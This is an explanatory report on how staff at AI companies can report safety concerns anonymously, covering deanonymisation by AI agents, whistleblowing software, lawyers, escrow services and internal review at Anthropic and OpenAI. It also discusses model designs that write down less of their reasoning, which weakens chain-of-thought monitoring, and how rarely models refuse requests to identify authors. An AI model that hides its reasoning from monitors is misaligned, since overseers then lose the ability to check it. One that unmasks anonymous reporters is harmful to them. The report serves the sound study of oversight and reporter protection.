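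A second test used material closer to an anonymous report. Anthropic had published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 of these, and it appeared to identify nine people correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. People are also easier to identify when they reveal more details. When the researchers tried to link film fans' posts across different Reddit forums, at a setting where 90% of the matches were right, they succeeded for 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

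### How GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop protect a reporter

Two free software packages show what a channel's designers can do about these risks. Companies and other organisations can use GlobaLeaks to run a reporting site, and news organisations use SecureDrop to receive documents from sources. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, which describes version 0.3 of the software, sets out what an attacker would learn from each part of the system.

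Both use Tor, a network that hides a visitor's internet address from the receiving site by passing the connection through several relays. GlobaLeaks also accepts reports from an ordinary browser, but warns those users that they are not anonymous, because third parties may log their address. The organisation running the site can require Tor. Tor does not hide the fact that someone is using it, which may attract attention in an office where hardly anyone else does. It also does not protect a user whose device has monitoring software that records what they type.

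The two systems also try to limit traces on the reporter's own device. GlobaLeaks uses no cookies and keeps the same web address throughout a visit, so the browser's history shows only that someone opened the home page. Its developers do not claim that this defeats a forensic examination. Anyone watching the network may be able to distinguish reporters from recipients by the pattern of their traffic, even without reading it.

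Like the vendors' hotlines, GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop give the reporter a code instead of an account. GlobaLeaks issues a random 16-digit receipt, which looks like a telephone number and so is easy to keep without arousing suspicion. SecureDrop uses a codename, which its developers encourage sources to memorise. In both systems, the server stores only a scrambled version of the code. But anyone who finds the code can read the replies and pose as the reporter.

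Encryption limits who can read a report once it arrives. GlobaLeaks encrypts each report so that the named recipients can open it but the server's administrators normally cannot. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption Protocol* warns that if an organisation switches on key escrow, a feature for recovering lost accounts, the people who hold the escrow keys may be able to open other users' accounts and data.

SecureDrop goes further, because the key that decrypts documents stays on a computer that never connects to the internet. Someone who seizes the server while it is switched off gets the encrypted documents but not the key. A hacker who controls a running server is much more dangerous. In version 0.3, the server handles each codename and document before encryption, and unencrypted text may stay in its memory for up to 24 hours.

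None of this protects a reporter from the person who receives her report. GlobaLeaks treats recipients as trusted. SecureDrop's developers assume that the host organisation wants to keep its sources anonymous and will resist demands to identify them. That is reasonable for a newspaper receiving documents about someone else, but a company that receives complaints about itself has a motive to find out who is complaining. If its own compliance staff hold the keys, encryption does not protect the reporter from them. The software would protect AI company staff better if an outside intermediary ran it.

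Removing a file's metadata can help protect the reporter, but a hidden date or author may help prove that the document is genuine. For this reason, GlobaLeaks leaves metadata in submitted files by default. Its developers suggest that recipients who share a document externally print it and hand over the paper copy, so that only the visible content is passed on. The original stays on the system, and anyone who holds it can still read the metadata.

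Rewriting by an intermediary is the only one of these defences that addresses writing style, and it can also remove facts. Desai and colleagues tested an automated version by asking Google's Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author of each text while keeping the content, and then had two models guess the authors again. On a set of private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the subject matter still identified the authors. Writers very familiar to Opus 5.5 were also hard to disguise. It correctly identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by such writers before rewriting, and 27.5 on average afterwards.

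A human intermediary should do better than this, because she can also cut facts that point to the reporter. But the redacted interviews show how much identifying information can remain after someone has removed the obvious identifiers. AI company staff face an extra risk, because an intermediary who rewrites a report with a commercial chatbot may be sending the original to the reporter's employer.

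The same companies own the best tools for identifying authors, and the tools' built-in safeguards are weak. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused most often, but they refused fewer than 2% of requests made through the programming interface. The researchers shared their findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. More refusals would help against a curious outsider, but a company could presumably switch them off for its own investigators. Staff therefore need a rule against trying to identify anonymous reporters, and someone with the power to enforce it.

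### The Barclays chief executive's search for a letter writer

Barclays, a British bank, had such a rule in 2016, and its chief executive broke it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, described the case in its *Final Notice* (2018).

On 21 June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The writer criticised the hiring of a senior employee and brought up how Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with concerns about the same person at a previous employer. Three days later a similar letter, supposedly from Barclays staff, reached the bank's New York office.

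Staley thought the first letter was a malicious attack by a former colleague outside the bank. On 28 June he asked the security department to find out who had sent it. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him not to, and he accepted their advice. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about the hiring process seemed unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean the bank was no longer treating the letter as a whistleblower's report. Without checking, he told the security department three days later that he had clearance to resume the search.

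The letter had come by post, so there were no network logs to examine. The security department sent the envelope to an employee in the United States, whose contacts found out the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The department then tried to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not obtain the footage and had not identified the author. The bank's rules had not protected the writer's identity, and usable footage might have revealed it.

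The FCA fined Staley £321,200 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £321,230 on the same day, according to its *Final Notice* (2018). The fines totalled £642,430, down from £917,800 because he settled early. The FCA stressed that Staley had a conflict of interest, because the letter was partly about him, and that he should have left the matter to the compliance department.

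Staley's position had some basis, because the bank's policy covered only employees and the first letter claimed to come from a shareholder. According to the FCA's announcement of the fines, new rules protecting "any person" took effect on 7 September 2016, a month after the search ended. But the bank's whistleblowing team already treated letters from insiders and outsiders the same way, partly because it was hard to tell them apart. This approach is safer for any channel, because an employee may pose as an outsider to widen the pool of possible authors, and a policy that protects only staff would leave her exposed for doing so.

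The policy allowed the bank to try to identify the author only if the whistleblowing team found that the allegations were false and malicious. In practice, that decision belonged to the compliance department. The rule was sound, but the security staff relied on the chief executive's statement that he had permission.

The British regulators did not fine Barclays itself. According to Law Gazette, they required it to report to them every year on how it handles whistleblowing, with personal attestations from senior managers. The bank's board did not learn of the search until early 2017, about six months after it began. If the security department had needed written approval from compliance before tracing anyone, the second search would probably have ended the day Staley ordered it.

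## Lawyers, non-profits and escrow services as independent intermediaries

Barclays' chief executive could start a search for the writer of a letter because the bank had the letter, the envelope and its own security department. An intermediary who works for the reporter, or for neither side, takes no instructions from the employer and can keep such evidence from it. Staff at AI companies can go to a lawyer, to AIWI's Third Opinion service, which puts anonymous questions to independent experts, or to Psst, a non-profit that keeps reports in a digital safe. The three differ greatly in how much the reporter has to reveal and what a court could get from them.

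### Hiring a lawyer

Suppose the employee who saw the cyberattack test wants a lawyer to report it for her. Before hearing the details, the lawyer checks for conflicts of interest, usually by searching the firm's records for her name and her employer's. Large firms often act for technology companies and may have to turn her away, so she may do better with a small firm that represents only employees. Once the lawyer takes her on, the employee explains what she saw and they decide what to leave out of the report. The lawyer then writes to the board or a regulator without naming her.

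When a lawyer sends an employee's report to the board, the lawyer and a few people at the firm know her name, but the board learns only what is in the letter. The lawyer can check her payslip and tell the board that the client is a current employee, which makes the report harder to dismiss than an unsigned one. This gives away little, since the board would probably assume an insider wrote it anyway.

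In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from making an employee or her lawyer reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. The privilege covers the conversation but not the facts, so if she told her lawyer about a test and later has to testify in a lawsuit, she can't refuse to describe the test on that basis. Company documents do not become privileged when she gives them to her lawyer. A client who uses a lawyer to further a crime or fraud loses the privilege, and a company that believes she stole trade secrets might argue that this exception applies.

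The employee's name may not be protected, because US courts do not usually treat a client's identity as privileged. In the best-known exception, *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a tax lawyer had sent the government a cheque for back taxes on behalf of clients he would not name. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to make him name them, because the names would have completed a confession the clients had made to him in confidence. Later courts have read the exception narrowly. The employee's lawyer could argue that naming her would also reveal a confidence, but the company could answer that she wanted the board to read her account.

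Lawyers are expensive, and the client normally pays. Some lawyers take securities cases for a share of any award, and the US securities regulator accepts anonymous tips that come through a lawyer. But nobody pays an award for a warning about a product that is dangerous but legal. AIWI fills part of this gap by connecting staff with lawyers who work for free and under privilege, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch.

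### Asking experts through Third Opinion

Few lawyers know enough machine learning to judge whether a test result is alarming, and the employee may not be sure herself. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a way for her to find out without disclosing anything confidential.

An employee uses Tor to fill in a form on a GlobaLeaks site that AIWI runs itself, asking a question that does not identify her or her employer. AIWI suggests she consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could tell where it came from. As with a vendor's hotline, she has to log back in to see replies. AIWI then arranges a call over anonymous calling software, with her camera off and no real name, to refine the question and choose experts. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Their answers can take several weeks, and she can send follow-up questions through AIWI.

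AIWI gives the example of Tom, who notices that his company does not publish its model test results. He first asks whether it should. During the call, he and AIWI change this to a question about which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes, and what leading labs have done so far. Similarly, the employee with the cyberattack test could ask how readily a model would have to plan attacks on infrastructure before the experts would oppose releasing it.

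The drawback is that no expert can look at her test. She gets a general answer and has to apply it to a case only she knows, which is the step she was least sure of. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that an answer will be correct.

AIWI's staff see a user's original question and hear her voice. The experts see only the edited question, and may draw on it in their own research if they don't reveal its source. By default she doesn't learn who the experts are, but she can require that only people whose names she knows see her question. AIWI also advises users to disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer.

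To verify a questioner's employment, AIWI asks only what type of organisation they work for, so that it can avoid experts with ties to that organisation. This is reasonable because nobody acts on the question and an impostor would gain only a general opinion, but it would be far too little for a channel that passes on accusations.

AIWI is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German non-profit. AIWI says it has no association with any AI company or government that would create a conflict of interest, but its description of the service does not name its funders. AI companies can still put legal pressure on an independent intermediary. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign.

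The server is in Germany, and AIWI deletes a conversation after 21 days of inactivity. Until then, a court could order AIWI to hand it over. Third Opinion gives no legal advice, so AIWI would probably have a weak claim to privilege. If the employee has followed the rules, though, the conversation doesn't include her name or her employer's.

Third Opinion does not report anything to anyone. If the employee is still worried after the experts answer, AIWI helps her find an organisation that can advise her under legal privilege, and helps her look for money to cover the cost. Where the law permits, it also introduces the experts to that organisation. This order is sensible because she first tells the full story to someone a court will usually not force to repeat it.

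### Psst's digital safe

Psst supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. A worker stores an encrypted account of what she knows in Psst's safe. She can ask for help immediately or leave the entry there in case colleagues store something related. If they do, Psst's lawyers can contact each worker and help them decide whether to come forward together. An unmatched entry may still be useful to her later as a record made at the time of the events.

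Psst is a non-profit that relies on philanthropy. The people most likely to read an employee's account are lawyers, and she depends on their discretion, as she would with her own lawyer. Nobody can check an entry before it is opened, so a lawyer would probably have to confirm where she works after contacting her.

How much a court could get from the safe depends on who can decrypt the entries. If only the depositor can, Psst can hand over only encrypted text. But Psst also has to identify entries about the same problem, which ordinary encryption would prevent. If its lawyers read the entries to compare them, they could claim privilege. That claim would be stronger for someone who had asked for legal advice than for someone who had left an entry in case others did too.

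### Information escrow and Callisto

In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and Cait Unkovic argued for holding reports in this way. One of their main examples was sexual harassment. The first person to accuse a powerful colleague takes most of the risk, since it is her word against his. Several victims may each be willing to report him only if someone else does so first, in which case none of them comes forward. Ayres and Unkovic proposed that each could lodge a complaint with an escrow agent, who would forward the complaints only once an agreed number of people had named the same person.

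Callisto, a US non-profit, put the idea into practice at two campuses in 2015. Students could write a time-stamped account of a sexual assault and choose to have the college receive it only if another student named the same attacker. They still had to trust the people who ran the system. In 2018 Anjana Rajan and colleagues published a cryptographic design, *Callisto*, that prevents even the operator from reading an entry before a match.

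The design works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the attacker's identity produces the line y = 3x + 7, and the 7 is the key that unlocks the reports. The first student's browser picks a value of x, say 2, and stores the point (2, 13). Anyone who sees only this point can't tell which line it is on, so the key could be anything. A second student names the same man, and her browser stores (5, 22). The slope is now (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, so the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The real system uses very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. After a match, the reports go to a counsellor with legal training, who contacts each student.

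Everyone who names the same man must get the same line, so an operator who could calculate lines from names could try every name on campus until one matched an entry. To prevent this, a separate key server helps the browser produce the line by mixing in its own secret, without access to the name. The operator then can't test guesses unless whoever runs the key server cooperates. This protection would matter even more at an AI company, where a list of all the unreleased models might fit on one page.

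Later designs are more flexible. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes an escrow that divides the operator's job among several organisations, so that no single one can open an entry, and lets reporters choose how many matching reports they want before anyone opens theirs.

These systems would be harder to use for AI risks than for assaults, because they can match assault reports by the attacker's name, and a dangerous test result may not have a name. One colleague might file a report about the cyberattack test under the model's code name and another under the date of the meeting, and the software would not match them. The escrow service could offer a fixed menu, such as company, model and type of danger, but broad categories would match unrelated reports and narrow ones would miss real matches. A lawyer who read the entries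 would make fewer such mistakes, but a person would then see reports that had not been matched.

The service also has to know that two entries come from different people. Otherwise a single employee could file twice to trigger a release, or a manager could file a decoy to find out whether anyone else had reported. *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), by the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, describes a partial solution called a "ring signature", which proves that a message came from some member of a listed group without showing which one. Later versions can also detect when the same person signs twice. An escrow service could use one to confirm that a reporter works at a company without learning her name, if staff have suitable digital keys and the service knows which keys are theirs.

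### How likely a match is in a small team

Suppose n people see a problem and each independently files a report with probability p. The chance that at least two file is 1 minus the chance that nobody files and the chance that exactly one does:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each of 10 people has a 0.2 probability of filing, there is a 10.7% chance that nobody files and a 26.8% chance that exactly one person does, which leaves a 62% chance of a match. At a filing probability of 0.05, the chance of a match is only about 9%.

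An ordinary channel needs only one report. If 10 people each have a 5% chance of using it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Escrow therefore has to attract many more filings to match that chance, and the last column of the table shows how many more.

| People who saw the problem | Chance of a match if each files with probability 0.2 | Chance of a match if each files with probability 0.05 | Filing probability that escrow needs to equal an ordinary channel at 0.05 |
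|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 26% | 2% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 62% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 25 | 97% | 36% | 0.10 |

Escrow does as well as an ordinary channel in a group of 25 if it makes people twice as willing to file, but in a team of three it has to make them almost five times as willing. Escrow is designed to increase willingness and may well have a large effect, but a fivefold increase would be hard to achieve. Many of the most worrying results at AI companies will probably be known to only a few people at first.

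A match also exposes people in a small team more than a single report does. If the company learns that two of the three people who saw a test have complained, each of the three has a 67% chance of being a reporter, compared with 33% for a single anonymous report. In a group of 25, the figures are 8% and 4%. However, the two reporters support each other's accounts, which makes the report harder to dismiss and might make retaliation look worse.

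The assumption that people file independently is unrealistic. Colleagues who share a worry often talk about it, which makes it more likely that they both file or that neither does. At low filing rates this tends to raise the chance of a match, but colleagues who already trust each other enough to discuss the worry could hire a lawyer together.

Escrow therefore suits problems that many people see but think someone else should report, like the security weaknesses Saunders described. The employee with the cyberattack test would do better to have a lawyer read her report now. If she does use escrow, she should look for a service that lets her set a date for a lawyer to open her entry even without a match, because the model could be released before anyone files a second report.

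### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired on 1 October 2026 had not used any of these services. Two of them dealt with outside safety experts as part of their work, and they disagree with OpenAI about whether they stayed within the rules.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written with Jasmine Wang and others, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal at OpenAI, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni told the Wall Street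 Journal, in a story republished by Hindustan Times, that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt when OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak says they communicated over OpenAI's internal Slack and over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of the investigation caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would not see enough.

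On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. The article set off a leak inquiry at OpenAI. According to Balesni, the company's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. A week after examining their phones, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

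OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger critical of the company. It later added that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, Financial Express reported. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but also had other reasons for the dismissals.

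The researchers say these explanations are a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details about what was wrong with how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, argued that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, although he had kept his managers informed.

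Wang, by contrast, says the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, which had nothing to do with outsiders. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

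OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, which rule each of them broke, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them. An employer can have good legal reasons not to publish such details, but those reasons don't explain withholding them from the people it fired.

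Even if the researchers broke a rule, OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they were troublesome. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who messaged outsiders on Signal or opened the wrong email. If those staff got only a warning, retaliation would look much more likely.

None of the three is known to have brought a legal claim. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but that suit was over the Hugging Face attack and alleged public nuisance and breaches of consumer protection law. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

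An independent intermediary could have done little for Korbak or Balesni, because OpenAI already knew that they were talking to Greenblatt. A lawyer might have told them to get written permission for each contact and each app. Phone checks like these are also a risk for people who do use an intermediary. A lawyer can refuse to hand over a client's file, but an employee who unlocks her phone for her employer may reveal that she has been calling a whistleblower lawyer.

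### Authorised work with an outside evaluator

A whistleblower decides for herself to report something, usually without the company's permission and often against its wishes. An employee who works with an evaluator on the company's behalf is not whistleblowing, because the company chooses the evaluator, agrees on what it may see and knows which employees are talking to it. This authorized work can turn into whistleblowing within a single conversation. Explaining the attack logs to METR would have been part of Korbak's job, but telling METR that his managers were hiding some of the logs would have been whistleblowing. He has not said that he made such a report.

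*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI fired the three employees two days after its president signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators. It accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a promise to let evaluators in does not give each employee the right to decide what the evaluators see. Koch has a stake in the argument, as does Scorah, who co-founded Psst.

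Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic set clearer rules for its own staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

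OpenAI announced later in October that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strict controls on what the companies share, including approved devices and limits on which model transcripts each researcher can view. These controls protect the companies' secrets, so an employee who wanted METR to keep her name from her employer would need a separate promise.

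METR has proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff in private, which would make its work more like a confidential reporting channel. The company might still know who attended an interview, so METR would protect staff better by interviewing everyone on a team than by interviewing only those who ask.

Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, but model architecture is among the exceptions because the company considers the risk of leaks too high. The OpenAI researchers feared that new architectures would make models harder to monitor. The rules would bar an Anthropic employee with the same fear from giving METR the details, and the employee would need to speak to a lawyer before telling anyone else outside the company.

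## Who reviews a report, and how independent they are

A lawyer or hotline vendor can keep a reporter's name from her employer, but someone still has to check whether she is right. At an AI company, the company's own staff nearly always do this, because outsiders normally can't open its test logs or delay a release. The outcome therefore depends on who reads the report inside the company and whether they can safely reach a conclusion their managers dislike.

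### Sorting, investigating, deciding and checking

Reviewing a report involves four tasks. Someone sorts it by working out what kind of complaint it is and who should handle it. Someone investigates the facts. Someone decides what the company will do, and someone else should check that decision. A small compliance office may do all four tasks itself, which saves time, but a bias in the sorting can then persist through the final check.

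A report can most easily disappear during sorting, because the reporter and the sorter may be the only people who know it exists. The sorter needs little money or expertise, but she does need the right to send a report past her own boss and protection from dismissal for doing so. It also helps if someone outside management can read a log of every report, including the ones she closed.

An investigator needs to be able to get records without asking the accused person's team, who would then learn about the investigation and could choose what to hand over. For a complaint about a cyberattack test, those records are the original log, the drafts of the test report and the messages about them. The investigator also needs their own budget, because an investigator who is a compliance lawyer usually can't judge whether a test was sound and may have to pay someone who can.

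Whoever decides on a report needs authority over the release and, ideally, no personal stake in it. Senior staff at frontier developers typically own equity, so complete independence is hard to find inside the company. A realistic minimum is someone who did not approve the conduct in question and does not work for anyone who did.

The most important thing about the person who checks the decision is who appointed them. A checker whom the chief executive hired and can fire will find it hard to fault the chief executive. The checker also needs to read the original file, because the people who made the decision will have written any summary of it. If the checker can't publish anything, management can ignore their advice.

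Anthropic has a demanding test of independence for outsiders who review its Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. The test wasn't written for people who review reports from staff, but it can be applied to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the outside reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has also had the power to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). No employee with equity could pass this test, so it is a useful measure of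 how far any internal reviewer falls short of independence.

### Who does each task at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI adopted in January (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns and misconduct differently.

| Task | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: safety concern | OpenAI: misconduct |
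|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The senior person the reporter chose | Compliance | Compliance, or whoever first receives the report |
| Investigating | Anthropic, with no named investigator | Compliance and subject experts, without a formal investigation | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal |
| Deciding | Not stated, though the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "addressing" reports | Compliance and the experts, or whoever they escalate it to | The "appropriate manager", with the investigator |
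| Checking | The board, through quarterly updates; a third party about once a year, on procedure only | Nobody named | Nobody named, though OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, and receives reports that someone has broken it. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy could therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. That board member may not be an outsider, because Anthropic's chief executive and president have both sat on the board. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team also helps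 handle reports, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who prevails if the team and the senior recipient disagree.

Anthropic's best safeguard is that its board gets a quarterly update on all reports of this kind, substantiated or not, so the recipient can't close a case and keep it from the directors without breaking the policy. How much this helps depends on what the updates contain, since a director would learn almost nothing from "one report, not substantiated." A report can also wait up to three months for the next update, or about six and a half weeks on average if reports arrive at random times. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly only once it has substantiated a report and found a material safety risk.

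The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures and explicitly excludes whether the outcomes were good. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic investigated promptly and kept proper notes without judging whether it reached the right conclusion.

The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee both have real influence over OpenAI's releases. The advisory group is internal and assesses severe risks. Under the plan OpenAI announced in 2023, the group would send recommendations to Sam Altman and the board, Altman and his team would decide on releases, and the board could reverse their decisions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee independent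 and gave it the power to delay releases. But a safety concern reaches either body only if Compliance and its experts think that appropriate. They can also take the concern no further if they conclude that the company has already made a business or policy decision with the right people involved.

When OpenAI reviews a safety concern, the reviewers ask whether the right people are deciding and whether they have enough information. OpenAI says the review is not "a formal investigation in nature" and is meant to help the company make the best safety decisions by giving staff more ways to contribute. This approach makes sense for honest disagreements. If a researcher thinks a safeguard is too weak and the head of her team thinks it is adequate, nobody has done anything wrong, and a formal investigation might discourage the next researcher from speaking up. The approach makes much less sense if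 someone has hidden the facts. For misconduct, OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest, gather documents and interview those involved, but it promises none of this for safety concerns.

It is also unclear how independent Compliance is. OpenAI calls it the "impartial function" in the part of the policy covering the European Union, but does not say who appoints or can remove its head. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal team, Human Resources and the executives, or whether the subject experts were internal or external.

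The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the strongest available answer on independence, that their reviewers could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. I wouldn't be reassured by this answer, because it is easy to give and outsiders can't check it.

 

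OpenAI also seems to have given a weaker answer to the survey question about how its reviewers get technical expertise. It selected the authority to consult internal experts but not a budget for outside experts.

### A report that a senior executive suppressed a test result

Suppose the employee who saw the cyberattack test makes an anonymous report that a vice president removed its result from the file decision-makers read before the release.

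When an OpenAI employee files a report through the Integrity Line, Compliance reads it. If the report could count as either misconduct or a safety concern, Compliance chooses which, and the choice matters a great deal.

If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, the question it asks suits her case well, because people who never saw the result did not have enough information. But the experts who advise Compliance may work for the vice president. If they say the test was flawed and leaving it out was a reasonable judgement, Compliance can close the matter. If Compliance instead escalates the report to "senior leadership", the vice president may be among those who receive it.

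If Compliance treats the allegation as misconduct, an investigator without a conflict of interest should collect the drafts and interview the people who worked on them. The investigator then reports to the appropriate manager to agree on an outcome. If the accused is a vice president, that manager might be the chief executive, who may have wanted the release just as much. OpenAI may inform the Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough, but does not promise to.

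At Anthropic, the employee must first show that the conduct breaches the Responsible Scaling Policy. She probably can, because Anthropic commits to including the results of its capability tests in its Risk Reports. She picks a recipient who doesn't work for the accused executive. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, document its findings and act on them if they support her. The recipient could still block the report by accepting the executive's explanation too readily, but the board would at least learn of the report.

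Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Any of them who knows about the test could notice that the result is missing, so the executive would have to deceive more than one reviewer. Sharing it this widely may also protect the reporter a little, because more people could have made the complaint.

An accusation against the chief executive is harder for both companies to review independently. Anthropic's promise to involve a board member applies to reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and any other executive the reporter chooses probably works for the chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive answers only to the board, but AIWI found no separate route in the company's policy for accusations against senior leaders.

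Neither company describes an appeal. At Anthropic, the employee could resend the report to a different recipient. At OpenAI, she could write back through the Integrity Line, but Compliance would read that message too. Her remaining option is to go to a public authority, and OpenAI points staff to the California attorney general's hotline.

### The arguments for and against internal review

OpenAI's main argument for handling safety concerns internally is that evaluating them "can be a high context endeavor". A number in a test log may look alarming to someone who doesn't know that the test was broken that week.

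The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. Greenblatt and two METR employees had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. But OpenAI controlled how long the investigators could stay, so the episode also shows the effect of a company giving outsiders too little time. Outside reviewers probably need either months of access or an insider who will help them honestly.

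Internal review is also faster. A colleague with the right permissions can open a test log the same afternoon, whereas Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports 30 days to comment. An outside review on that schedule would come too late to help an employee worried about a release next week.

The companies' concern about trade secrets is legitimate, but they already share secrets with law firms and auditors under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic forbids its outside reviewers to disclose details such as a model's architecture or size, but lets them publish concerns about its conduct. A similar agreement could cover reviewers of staff reports.

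Critics object most to the conflict of interest. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. A lawyer with that duty can still investigate honestly, since companies often benefit from learning about a problem early. But the company's interest can differ sharply from the whistleblower's if the finding would delay an important release or help someone sue.

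Legal privilege adds to the problem. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, so the company decides whether to waive it. An employee may tell the lawyers everything she knows, lose her job, sue, and then find that the company refuses to produce its investigation notes, though she could still try to obtain the test log itself. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy contains no assurance that the company won't claim privilege over its discussions of a report. OpenAI would have a defensible reason to keep that option, because lawyers write more candidly when they don't expect an opponent to read their notes.

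Insiders' context and speed are good reasons to let them investigate but much weaker reasons to let them check the result, because a director who reads a finished file doesn't have to understand every test or answer the same day. A company could therefore keep its internal investigators and still let an outsider see every file they close.

### Ombudspersons, law firms, board committees and shared panels

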